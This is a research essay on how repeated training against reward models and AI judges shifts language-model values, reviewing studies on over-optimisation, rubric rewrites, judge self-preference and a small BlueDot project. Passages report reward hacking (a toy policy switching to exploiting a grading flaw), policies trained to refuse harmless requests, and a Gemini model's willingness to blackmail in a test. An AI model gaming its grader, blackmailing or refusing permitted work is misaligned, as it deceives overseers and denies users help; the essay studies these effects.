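The final share depends only on gap × rounds / β. Ten rounds with a gap of 0.5 and β = 1 therefore give the same policy as one round with a gap of 5, or one round with a gap of 0.5 and β = 0.1. The last case uses a fixed reference, so a fixed reference doesn't guarantee a moderate result. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* proves more generally that a large enough reward gap relative to β puts almost all the probability on one reasoning strategy, whether the penalty uses KL or the related Jensen-Shannon divergence.

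In one experiment, the equivalence held for the reward used in training but not for a better measure of quality. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a model with one billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. One run had β = 0.3 and reset its reference every 200 steps, and the other had β = 0.06 and no resets. By step 1,200 the two runs had similar scores from the reward model used in training, as expected. But a larger reward model, which stood in for true human preferences, rated the run with resets considerably higher. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to resets leading training through regions where the smaller reward model is more accurate. So two runs with the same judge, the same total pressure and similar scores can still produce different answers. The experiment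 measured quality, but I see no reason why the same could not happen with values.

### Policy gradients and rare behaviours

PPO, GRPO and similar methods take many small steps instead of solving each round exactly. In the simplest model of them, each behaviour i has a number θᵢ, called a logit, and its probability pᵢ is proportional to exp(θᵢ). The slope of the average reward with respect to θᵢ is

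pᵢ × (rᵢ − average reward)

Training adds η times this slope to the logit, where η is the learning rate. With only two behaviours, gambling at share p and caution at 1 − p, write g for the reward gap. Gambling's reward is (1 − p)g above the average, so its logit rises by ηp(1 − p)g. Caution's logit falls by the same amount, and so

change in log-odds = 2ηp(1 − p)g

With a KL penalty and resets, the log-odds rise by g/β per round whatever p is. Here the rise is tiny when p is near zero, because the policy seldom produces the behaviour and so seldom gets rewarded for it. The starting share therefore matters much more, as the time needed to pass one half shows:

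| Update | Starting from 10% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers, q = 0.6 | 12 rounds | 25 rounds |
| KL penalty with resets, g = 0.5, β = 1 | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
| Policy gradient, g = 0.5, η = 0.1 | about 130 steps | about 1,080 steps |

A gradient step is much smaller than a round, so the times are comparable only within each row. When the start is ten times rarer, the first two updates take roughly twice as long and the policy gradient takes eight times as long.

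Policy gradients can also change a value on which the judge has no preference. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that when two behaviours share the highest reward, the one that starts out more common keeps extending its lead throughout training. For example, a policy might initially solve a task cautiously 30% of the time, solve it boldly 10% of the time and fail otherwise, with equal rewards for the two kinds of success. By the time failures are down to 1%, the cautious share is 95% and the bold share 4%. An exact KL-penalised update would have kept the original three-to-one ratio, giving shares of about 74% and 25%.

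The research group Geodesic studies these effects in toy models with three behaviours. In one model, two behaviours have equal rewards and start out equally likely. They stay equally likely under exact gradients, but when the update uses a finite sample of answers, whichever behaviour is sampled more often early on tends to take over. This is a form of random drift, and it leads different runs to different outcomes. Large batches and a low learning rate reduce the differences between runs.

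Another of Geodesic's models has unequal rewards. An AI can attempt a coding task honestly, which works 80% of the time, or exploit a flaw in the grading, which always works. If exploitation starts out rare enough, the policy first learns to be honest. For example, if the policy begins with 20% honest attempts, 2% exploits and 78% failures that earn nothing, the logit for honesty at first rises more than seven times as fast as the logit for exploitation, despite the lower reward. With enough further steps, though, the policy always switches to exploitation, so a run that has been stable for a long time may still not have converged.

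Geodesic stresses that toy models don't prove that language models behave this way, but there is some evidence from a real, if artificial, case. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Gemma 3 1B to answer half the time as "Alice" and half the time as "Bob". Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the opposite. They then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. The reward didn't depend on the name, but it selected Alice's whole pattern of behaviour, including how she handled B questions, which the training never tested.

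*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem in which the original model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Exact policy gradients make that answer exponentially rare, even as the average reward keeps rising, because other good answers grow faster. Recovery then takes exponentially many steps. A penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't prevent this, because the penalty has to be weak to allow any large improvement. A strong penalty with regular resets does prevent it. If training solves each round accurately enough, then on most prompts the best answer always remains at least half as common as in the original model. The resets therefore keep the judge's favourite answer from disappearing during training, although they also let a small preference accumulate without limit.

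### Why the average is not enough

When a prompt has only two types of answer, the share p of one type determines the whole distribution. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* points out that this allows a one-generation equation to be applied over successive generations using only the mean. With more types, this requires further assumptions.

With many prompts, the average share isn't enough to predict the change, even for a yes-or-no value. The average of p(1 − p) over prompts equals the value calculated from the average share, minus the variance of the share between prompts. Suppose the policy gambles 10% of the time on half the prompts and 50% of the time on the rest. Its average is 30%, and with q = 0.9 the formula applied to that average predicts a rise of 16.8 points, but the actual rise is 13.6 points. Selection also keeps changing the variance, so the error changes from round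 to round.

Agreement is harder to deal with because it shifts as training changes the pool. For example, a judge might select only for brevity, picking the shorter answer nine times in ten. At the start, 10% of answers are short. The gambling rate is 80% among short answers and 40% among long ones, so it is 44% overall. Training makes short answers more common but leaves the rate within each group unchanged, because the judge ignores gambling. The overall rate rises to 66% by round 4 and settles at 80%.

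The correlation between the judge's scores and gambling starts at 0.24, rises to 0.40 by round 4 and falls to 0.05 by round 8, although the judge does not change. The final rate of gambling in this loop depends on how many of the short answers in the first pool happened to be gambles. If only 20% of them had been, training against the same judge would have lowered gambling to 20%.

A small dislike of gambling makes the path stranger. Let the loop use a KL penalty with resets, and suppose each round multiplies the weight of short answers by e (about 2.718) and that of gambling answers by 0.905. Starting from the same pool:

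| Round | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share that gambles | 44% | 53% | 68% | 60% | 35% | 17% |

Gambling rises for the first five rounds because the judge prefers short answers, and gambling is more common in them. Once nearly all the answers are short, length no longer distinguishes them, so the judge's slight dislike of gambling decides which ones it prefers, and gambling falls. Good data from the first five rounds would therefore show that training against this judge increases gambling, but would not show where the loop settles. Forecasting that requires tracking the joint distribution of length and gambling, and assuming that the policy doesn't learn a new combination on its own, such as brief, careful answers that were rare in the first pool.

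### Judges that only compare

A reward model gives every answer a score, so the answers can always be ranked. A judge that compares answers in pairs may not produce a consistent ranking. For example, it might prefer a bold answer to a cautious one for its confidence, the cautious answer to a balanced one for its clarity, and the balanced answer to the bold one for its honesty about risk.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse repeated training against judges of this sort. They use Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that works directly with the probability that one answer beats another. An answer's reward is its average chance of beating an opponent from some pool of answers, and the best policy is again the reference multiplied by exp(reward/β). (They write β for the inverse of the quantity that has this name here.)

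Two settings control how much each round depends on the results of earlier rounds. α is how closely the reference follows the current policy, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for a reference reset to the current policy every round. λ is the share of sampled answers that come from the current policy instead of a fixed source. The analysis covers one prompt with a fixed list of possible answers. It assumes that the judge's win probabilities never change and that every round reaches the exact optimum.

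With two answers, gambling's win rate exceeds caution's by q − ½ whatever the opponents are, so λ has no effect. The log-odds settle at

log-odds of the original reference + (q − ½) / (β(1 − α))

Values of α between 0 and 1 cover the cases between a fixed reference (α = 0) and a fully reset one (α = 1). With q = 0.9 and β = 0.8, one round adds 0.5 to the log-odds, as in the earlier example. A fixed reference again takes the share from 10% to 15%. With α = 0.9, the share settles at 94%, the same as after ten full resets, and with α = 1 it converges to 100%.

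For any number of answers, Chen and colleagues prove that the loop converges to a single policy from every starting point if

α + λ‖A‖/(2β) < 1

Here A is the table of win probabilities with ½ subtracted from each entry, and ‖A‖ is its largest singular value, which measures how strong the judge's preferences are overall. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the two-answer loop with α = 0.9 and λ = 1 converges even though the left-hand side is 1.15.

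A loop that converges can still lose nearly all variety in its answers. When the judge ranks answers consistently and its preferences never weaken as answers get further apart in the ranking, full resets end with all the probability on the top answer. With α below 1, every answer keeps some probability, but the top answer's share can get arbitrarily close to 100% as α approaches 1. Chen and colleagues conclude that a more diverse reference model cannot fundamentally prevent this. They also name sampling from the current policy as a cause, but their lower bound on the top answer's share contains the factor λ(1 − λ), which is zero when the loop samples only from its current policy, so the bound gives no information about that case.

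Circular preferences can prevent the loop from settling at all. Take three answers, each of which beats the next with probability ½ + a, and a uniform original reference and fixed source. The even mixture of all three is a fixed point, but it is unstable when

α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1

The policy then circles around the mixture indefinitely. With full resets and any sampling from the current policy, this happens no matter how strong the penalty is. With α = 0.9 and λ = 1, judges that prefer each answer 60% of the time cause cycling only if β is below about 0.13, while judges that do so 90% of the time cause it if β is below about 0.53. The measured value would then rise and fall even if the judge never changed, and the result would depend on which round was measured.

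To see how often each problem might arise, Chen and colleagues built preference tables from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored answers on several qualities. They compared each pair of answers on one randomly chosen quality, which makes circular preferences possible. They kept 118 tables with cycles and 4,924 with a consistent ranking, and ran the equations for 3,000 rounds on each. Raising α or λ/β made the swings larger for the tables with cycles and the final policies more concentrated for the others. These were simulations of the formula with four answers per prompt, and did not use a language model. The counts also depend on this way of building the tables, but suggest that concentration is a much more common danger than cycling.

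## Experiments that change the pressure or the judge

The simplest way to test the effect of optimisation pressure is to train against one judge several times, harder each time, with everything else fixed. Experimenters can test the judge's effect by keeping the training the same and changing the judge, or the preference data that stand in for one. Researchers have done both with real language models, although most of the experiments on pressure measured the quality of the answers rather than their values.

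### A gold model in place of people

An experiment on pressure has to measure whether the answers improve, and asking people to judge every policy at every level of pressure would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. Gao and colleagues used these labels to train smaller reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a policy against each one. The optimisation did not use the gold scores, so they show what happens to the quality that the smaller reward model is meant to measure.

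They applied the pressure in two ways. One was PPO without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy itself, but the kept answers follow a new distribution, and its KL divergence from the original is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.96 for the best of 6 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula as an upper bound, and the true divergence can be far lower when the policy has few possible answers. Suppose a policy can write only "coin flip" or "$50", each half the time. Keeping the best of 1,000 makes the answer the judge prefers almost certain, so the divergence is about log 2, or 0.69, rather than 5.9. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024)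 therefore uses the winning answer's original probability to estimate the divergence. The difference matters for tests of values, which often use short answers with only two or three options.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score first rises with pressure and then falls, while the small judge's own score keeps rising. This is over-optimisation. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves are

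best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The original policy's gold score is set to zero. The constant α describes how much the judge helps at first, and β describes how quickly it starts to mislead. (This β is not the weight of a KL penalty.) If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, and the gain is gone by d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger judges had a smaller β. Policy size made little difference, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

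Noise in the judge can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra point of score then brings half a point of quality on average, so quality rises more slowly than the score but doesn't fall. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike any the judge learned from. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, and the judge may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. In the breeder's product, the agreement between score and quality drops as training changes the pool, and it can turn negative.

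More pressure can therefore raise or lower quality, even with one judge and one starting policy. In the toy example based on the work of Shapira and colleagues, gambling likewise fell under weak pressure and rose under strong pressure. A statement such as "pressure added 0.2 to the drift" makes sense only for a particular range of pressure.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare pressure between methods. PPO diverged far more than best-of-n for the same gain in gold score, partly because a policy can change in many ways unrelated to the reward. Adding a KL penalty to PPO did not improve the gold score at any given divergence and only made the run settle sooner, much as early stopping would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. Ackermann and colleagues' later experiment, in which resetting the reference improved quality, suggests the warning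 was justified.

DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard and found that the curve describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods well. Smaller models, and models kept closer to the reference model, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting the training objective for length did not stop the decline.

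### How much pressure the data support

Gao and colleagues found that a judge trained on more comparisons withstands more pressure. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their judges were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data helped considerably, but repeating the same data four times didn't help. They found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, every possible answer has a hidden quality drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the judge learns only from M comparisons. The average gain in quality is then at most

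σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The K part limits how strongly the policy can favour the best answers. The other part comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and the policy can do no better than pick the best suitable one among them. The best of N draws from a normal distribution improves only with the square root of log N. With p = 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by 24%. Once K is larger than about log(pM), the policy has little to gain from further pressure and may only exploit the judge's mistakes.

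To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and judges with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each judge they searched for the n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n sampling gave the highest gold score. The peak rose with the square root of log M, as predicted, even when noise reversed a third of the labels. But for the smallest judge, log M fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation compared with 99.2% for its square root, so the steeply diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula. The experiment only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so it doesn't show what a hundred rounds of updates would do.

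### Retraining the judge between rounds

Retraining the judge on the policy's latest answers should limit over-optimisation, and Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict by how much. Divide a run of total distance d into k rounds with a fresh judge for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

d(α − β log d + β log k)

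Retraining over k rounds adds βd log k to the gold score. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 10, the final gold score is 0.8 after a single run and 6.3 after four rounds. That improvement looks too large to be realistic, and Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail when the rounds become very short.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a reward model and then a policy in each of four rounds. Each round began with the latest policy generating pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the better answer in each pair. They then trained a new reward model, starting each time from the same 70-million-parameter model, and trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They repeated nearly every setup with eight random seeds.

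Over-optimisation shrank from round to round. In round one, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By round four, the gold score stayed positive, and the judge's scores were much closer to it. Most setups improved little after the third round, and all of them still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth.

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the judge's training data: only the latest comparisons, all comparisons so far, or a sample from all rounds that kept the total constant. Using all comparisons worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. But by round four that judge had been trained on four times as many comparisons as the others, so part of its advantage must come from quantity. The judge trained only on the latest data is a cleaner test of freshness, because it had no more comparisons in round four than in round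 one. It still withstood pressure much better in round four, although this setup was run with only four seeds. Combining judges from different rounds, by averaging either their scores or their weights, added little with the small reward models. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the judges' scores or taking the lowest one did nearly as well as using all the data.

The original fine-tuned policy was the most reliable starting point for each round. Policies that carried on from the previous round over-optimised again in round two, and their average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four, even though the judge was new each time. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety, which leaves even a good judge little to choose from. Starting from a mixture of the old and new weights led to steady improvement on average, but the seeds that had over-optimised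 badly did not recover. Restarting from the original policy limits how far it can improve, because each round has to repeat the earlier progress.

This result is a problem for Gao and colleagues' formula, which assumes that the policy continues from round to round, so that the distances add up. Continuing did worst here, and a policy that has over-optimised doesn't begin the next round with the same α and β. The result also seems to contradict Ackermann and colleagues, whose policy benefited from continuing with a reset reference. The penalty may explain some of the difference, since its weight was 0.3 in their run with resets and only 0.0001 here, which is too weak to keep the policy close to any reference.

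Restarting the policy also discards any value drift stored in its weights, as it mostly did in Roe and colleagues' runs. But the judge's new training data still come from the latest policy. If that policy gambles too much, the next judge will learn mostly from comparisons between gambling answers and may become poor at judging cautious ones. The earlier policy can therefore still have some influence on the restarted one through the judge.

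### What a gold score can show about values

In all these gold-model experiments, the gold model scored general quality. Gold scores can show that a policy moves away from a fixed standard when it exploits a judge's mistakes, and how much pressure this takes. If the gold model scored caution instead, the same design would measure a kind of value drift.

However, a general gold score can easily miss such drift. Suppose the gold model scores answers the same whether or not they gamble, but the small judge has learned by accident to score gambling slightly higher. Training could then raise the gambling rate from 50% to 100% without changing the gold score. The gold score could also collapse because the answers have become repetitive, while the gambling rate stays at 50%.

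The gold model's leanings count as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Their gold model and small judges were all built on GPT-3 models, so a leaning that came from GPT-3 could be present in both and never show up as an error. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model based on Llama and judges based on Qwen, which makes this less likely, but finding out how the trained model's values changed would still require measuring them.

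### Preference data with and without a value gap

Bhatia and colleagues did measure them, on the 550 contested questions described earlier. They used Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They first ran supervised fine-tuning on each model with either WildChat or Alpaca, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers. They then trained it with PPO, DPO or SimPO on one of two popular sets of preference pairs, UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses no reference model and updates the model much less once the chosen answer leads the rejected one by a set margin.

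They report the size of each change in stance, which they call drift magnitude, and its drift time. Drift time is the fraction of training that passes before the probability of the stance comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point.

Supervised fine-tuning shifted the models toward the stances in its training data. In WildChat, 72% of the relevant conversations were neutral, often because the chatbot had refused to take a side, and models trained on them became more neutral. In Alpaca, 67% of the relevant examples were supportive, and models trained on them became more supportive. Preference training then changed the models' stances little, and Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it causes "minimal to no value drift".

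Some of the paper's figures do not fully support that conclusion. On UltraFeedback, DPO raised support for action on climate change by only 0.01, but PPO raised it by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27. For comparison, the large early shift towards neutrality on immigration during fine-tuning was 0.38.

They attribute the small changes to the fact that the two answers in a typical pair express nearly the same values and differ in things like tone and length. With so little variation to select from, choosing one answer over the other can't move the value much. They checked this by estimating the stances of the chosen and rejected answers, which were very close in most pairs.

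They then built pairs with a large gap. For 9,453 prompts taken from the same two datasets, a larger Qwen model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version of the data the supporting answer was always the chosen one, and in the other version the labels were reversed. Since the text is identical in both versions, only the direction of the preference differs. These are the changes in the favoured stance for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had trained on WildChat:

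| Topic and favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |

DPO clearly can change values when the preference pairs differ in them, which supports the explanation. The abortion figures don't fit Bhatia and colleagues' further claim that DPO mainly amplifies stances the model already holds and moves it only part of the way towards others. The share of neutral answers fell by 0.86 when the labels favoured support, so at least 86% of answers were neutral before DPO, and both other stances were rare. DPO made either of them dominant, depending on the labels.

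Nor does the table show that PPO preserves values in general. Bhatia and colleagues attribute its small effect to the KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow more drift. But PPO also learns only from answers that the policy writes itself, and a policy that is almost always neutral seldom writes anything else. DPO gets the opposing answers ready-made. When training started from the Alpaca model, which takes sides more often, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37, more than DPO's 0.26, and opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54. (The paper prints the same magnitudes for an Alpaca-trained Llama and an Alpaca-trained Qwen model. One set is presumably a copying error, so it is uncertain which model these figures describe.)

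In the comparison between methods, DPO's learning rate was twenty times that of PPO and SimPO, so some of its larger effect may come from stronger pressure rather than the method itself. The results tables also give only one figure for each condition, so they don't show how much results would vary between runs.

The explanation about popular datasets needs one more check. Bhatia and colleagues measured the unsigned distance between the stances in each pair, but the policy moves with the average signed difference between chosen and rejected answers. If 95% of pairs showed no difference and the other 5% always favoured the supportive answer, nearly all the distances would be zero, but the selection differential would be 0.05. That could matter over many rounds, and it might explain some of the drift that PPO and SimPO produced on UltraFeedback. The synthetic data also contained only prompts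 on contested topics, while the popular datasets mix them with other prompts. Varying only the gap between chosen and rejected answers, with the same mix of prompts, would separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the prompts.

### Changing the judge's instructions

When the judge is a prompted language model, an experimenter can change its preferences by rewriting its rubric, the written criteria for a good answer. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied rewrites that look harmless and pass the usual check that the judge still agrees with human preferences on a benchmark. The judge's weights and the answers stayed the same. The table shows how often the judge, Qwen3-14B, agreed with human labels before and after the rewrite. The last column shows how often a policy trained on the judge's labels from after the rewrite beat one trained on its labels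 from before, according to a separate model.

| Task | Benchmark | Other prompts | Policy's win rate on other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 72.8% → 73.2% | 61.9% → 52.4% | 40.2% |
| Harmlessness, first pair of datasets | 67.4% → 69.1% | 69.8% → 62.7% | 41.7% |
| Harmlessness, second pair of datasets | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% | not tested |

Benchmark agreement rose slightly in every row, while agreement elsewhere fell by 7 to 28 points. Human raters and other language models tended to prefer the new rubrics to the originals, so the rewrites weren't obviously bad. One new harmlessness rubric treated not engaging as the safest response, and the policy trained on its labels began to refuse harmless requests.

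Policies trained on relabelled benchmark data also did poorly on benchmark prompts, the kind on which the judge had passed its check, winning only 43.1% of comparisons on helpfulness and 33.7% on harmlessness. This can happen because accuracy measures how often a judge is wrong, but not in which direction. If two judges are each wrong on 27 pairs out of 100, they have the same accuracy. But if one makes its mistakes at random and the other always errs in favour of refusal, only the second trains the policy to refuse.

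Ding and colleagues selected these rewrites to cause a shift, so the figures show what is possible rather than typical. When they revised the rubrics only to improve benchmark accuracy, agreement on other prompts changed by between −4.7 and +2.4 points. Ordinary editing can evidently move a judge's preferences slightly in either direction without anyone noticing. A majority vote of three judges recovered at most 3.7 points of the deliberate shift. Requiring the rubric to pass a second benchmark helped in some cases, but in the worst case the full 28-point drop remained.

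### Leanings from the base model

A reward model has no rubric, but it starts with biases from the language model it is built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models, some built on Llama and some on Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the reward for every word in the model's vocabulary. The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", while the Gemma-based models gave them to words about communion, such as "love" and "friends". The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

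The developers of these models also used different data and methods, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma model, with the same preference data and settings. The gap appeared again. With 77,000 preference pairs, it was widest early in training, narrowed for about a third of the run and then stayed roughly constant. In their experiments, it took about 100,000 pairs to bring Llama and Gemma close together, and even then both still differed from Qwen. Two reward models from other researchers still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method is designed to preserve more of the original language model.

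The leaning was present before any reward training. Both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions of Llama gave agency words relatively higher probabilities than Gemma did. Christian and colleagues also treated the difference between two models' log-probabilities as the reward that would turn one model into the other. In all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models they tested, the reward for turning Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love", and the gap mostly grew with model size.

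Such a leaning could have a larger effect in a loop than its size suggests. Wolf and colleagues built every new judge from the same small model and trained it on at most 4,000 comparisons. If their judges behaved like those of Christian and colleagues, each would have started with the same leaning and had little data to correct it, so retraining would not have averaged it out. A policy from the same family as the judge would add to the problem because its starting probabilities would favour the same words as the reward.

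These are inferences, because Christian and colleagues did not train a policy against their reward models. One-word answers are also very different from normal use. A reward model may prefer "freedom" as a single word, while its scores for six paragraphs of financial advice show almost no agreement with how much each paragraph favors agency.

### Judges that favour their own answers

The bias of prompted judges towards answers from their own model family may have a similar origin. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested for this bias with criteria that a program can check, so the judges' errors could not be explained as differences in taste. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if it was their own. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 20% of other models'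 failures would wrongly pass more than 30% of its own. On medical conversations, where the criteria leave more room for opinion, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points. Combining several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

The effect varies greatly between judges. *UDA* (2025) compared how models rated their own answers with how other judges rated them, and found differences from −38% to +90% on one benchmark, so some models rated themselves lower than other judges did. An experimenter therefore has to measure whether a particular judge has this bias.

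A judge can favour models that were trained on its own text or on text from related models. *Preference Leakage* (2025) trained student models on text from one language model and then had a language model judge them. Its score for favouritism averaged 23.6% when the judge was the same model that had written the training text, 8.9% when the two belonged to the same series, and 2.8% when they came from different series of one family. Developers often use the arrangement with the highest score, fine-tuning a policy on text from a strong model and then using that model as the judge.

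Most of these measurements compare answers from different models. In a judged loop, however, the policy may write every answer in a pool, and an equal bonus for all of them doesn't change which ones the loop keeps. Self-preference affects selection only if some answers resemble the judge's own writing more than others do. The loop would then favour those answers and any values that tend to accompany that style.

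*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers some evidence that the relationship between judge and policy matters even when the judge scores the policy's own answers. It tested whether judges with a hidden trait, such as preferring one animal to another, would pass the trait on through their scores. In eight settings where the effect was already established, the policy's preference moved towards the trait by 0.041 on average when the judge was built on the same model as the policy. With a different judge of 8 billion parameters, the average was −0.007 if the judge came from the same family and +0.012 if it came from another. In one setting, the researchers scored the same training answers with a judge built on the policy's own model and with a judge from another family. The first judge's scores pushed the policy towards the trait in all 16 runs, while the second's pushed it away in 13.

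## A value installed in small models and followed through judged rounds

Few of these experiments recorded how much the answers in a pool differed in value, or how closely the judge's preferences followed that difference. *Value dynamics* measured both in every round, along with the policy's value after each update, so it can test the one-round theory on real models. One researcher completed the project in five weeks at BlueDot, which teaches AI safety courses.

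### Installing a value and scoring it

The project used two models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, with 4 and 7 billion parameters. The researcher first fine-tuned them either to seek risk or to write insecure code, so that each loop began with a known value that could rise or fall. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes both recipes, which came from earlier research. A risk-seeking training answer might be to take a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. The insecure-code answers contain security flaws such as memory leaks.

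The coding value is harder to measure than the gambling value, which is easy to count. The policy answers three fixed questions about its own coding habits, and a frozen copy of the base model, from before the value was installed, scores how insecure the answers are from 0 to 1. Bozoukov and colleagues put similar questions to models they had trained on insecure code, such as "Is the code you write vulnerable?", and 82% to 85% of the replies correctly described the trained behaviour. Self-description is therefore a reasonable guide at the start. Further training could make it unreliable, because a policy might learn to call its code secure while still writing vulnerable code.

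The three questions could also miss wider effects. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts earlier findings that fine-tuning on insecure code could make models toxic on prompts unrelated to programming. The loops might have raised or lowered such toxicity too, but the project did not measure it.

The two values seem to be separate. Bozoukov and colleagues found that the internal directions that produce each self-description in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model are nearly unrelated. A rule that works for both values has therefore passed two fairly different tests.

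In each loop, the judge compared six candidates with an alternative answer and kept two of the candidates. The researcher varied the judge, the source of the candidates and the source of the alternatives. The alternative sets the standard for the comparison. If the judge strongly prefers all six candidates to the alternative, its verdicts may barely separate them, and small differences would then decide which two it keeps.

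### From the kept answers to the next value

The project's simplest rule assumes perfect transmission, so it predicts that the next measured value will equal the mean value of the kept answers. If the policy gambles 60% of the time and 75% of the kept answers gamble, the rule predicts that it will gamble 75% of the time on the next test.

Over 340 rounds, the rule's average error was 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.128 for predicting that the value would stay the same. The write-up reports these errors with each complete experimental condition held out, which makes no difference to this rule because it has no parameters to fit.

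Some of the rule's 0.081 error must come from measurement. If a policy gambles exactly half the time, the rate measured from 50 answers will differ from 0.50 by about 0.056 on average. The rule may therefore be more accurate than it appears.

"No change" is a weak baseline, however, especially in loops that take candidates from another model. Suppose a policy gambles 90% of the time, and all the candidates come from a model that gambles 30% of the time. Even if the judge picks at random, about 30% of the kept answers will be gambles, and the policy will move towards 30% as it learns from them. The rule would be nearly right and "no change" badly wrong, even though the judge favoured neither kind of answer. A stronger baseline would predict the next value from the mean of the whole pool. The reported errors support the claim that these policies end up close to the answers they train on, but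 they don't show how much of the movement the judge caused.

Even that claim may not extend to larger models with more varied training. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studies traits that a version of Google's Gemini picked up from supervised fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. Removing the training examples that seemed responsible often failed to remove the trait. Dropping some small sets of prompts did not remove date confusion and blackmail, but keeping those prompts and having a different model write the answers did.

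One possible reason is that answers can show a trait too mildly for a filter to detect it. Another is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from a closely related model's text even when the text seems unrelated to those traits. Both could affect a judged loop, where the policy normally writes its own training data. The judge might keep only cautious-looking answers from a risk-loving policy, giving a kept mean of zero, but the policy might still gamble in situations the training prompts didn't cover. The one-round rule is most reliable when the training and test prompts are similar, as they were for the gambles.

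### Spread times agreement

The rule needs the kept answers, so it can't be used until the judge has chosen them. To estimate what the judge will choose, the project multiplies spread by agreement, which is the breeder's product without selection intensity. Across 367 rounds with recorded judge scores, spread times agreement accounted for 80% of the variation in the actual selection differentials (R² = 0.80).

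Leaving out the intensity makes little difference in these loops, because it is about 1.10 when a loop keeps two of six answers. If a loop kept only the best answer, the intensity would be about 1.46, and the product without it would be too low by almost a third. The project varied what the judge preferred and what it could choose from, but every loop kept two of six, so the project does not test how drift changes with optimisation pressure.

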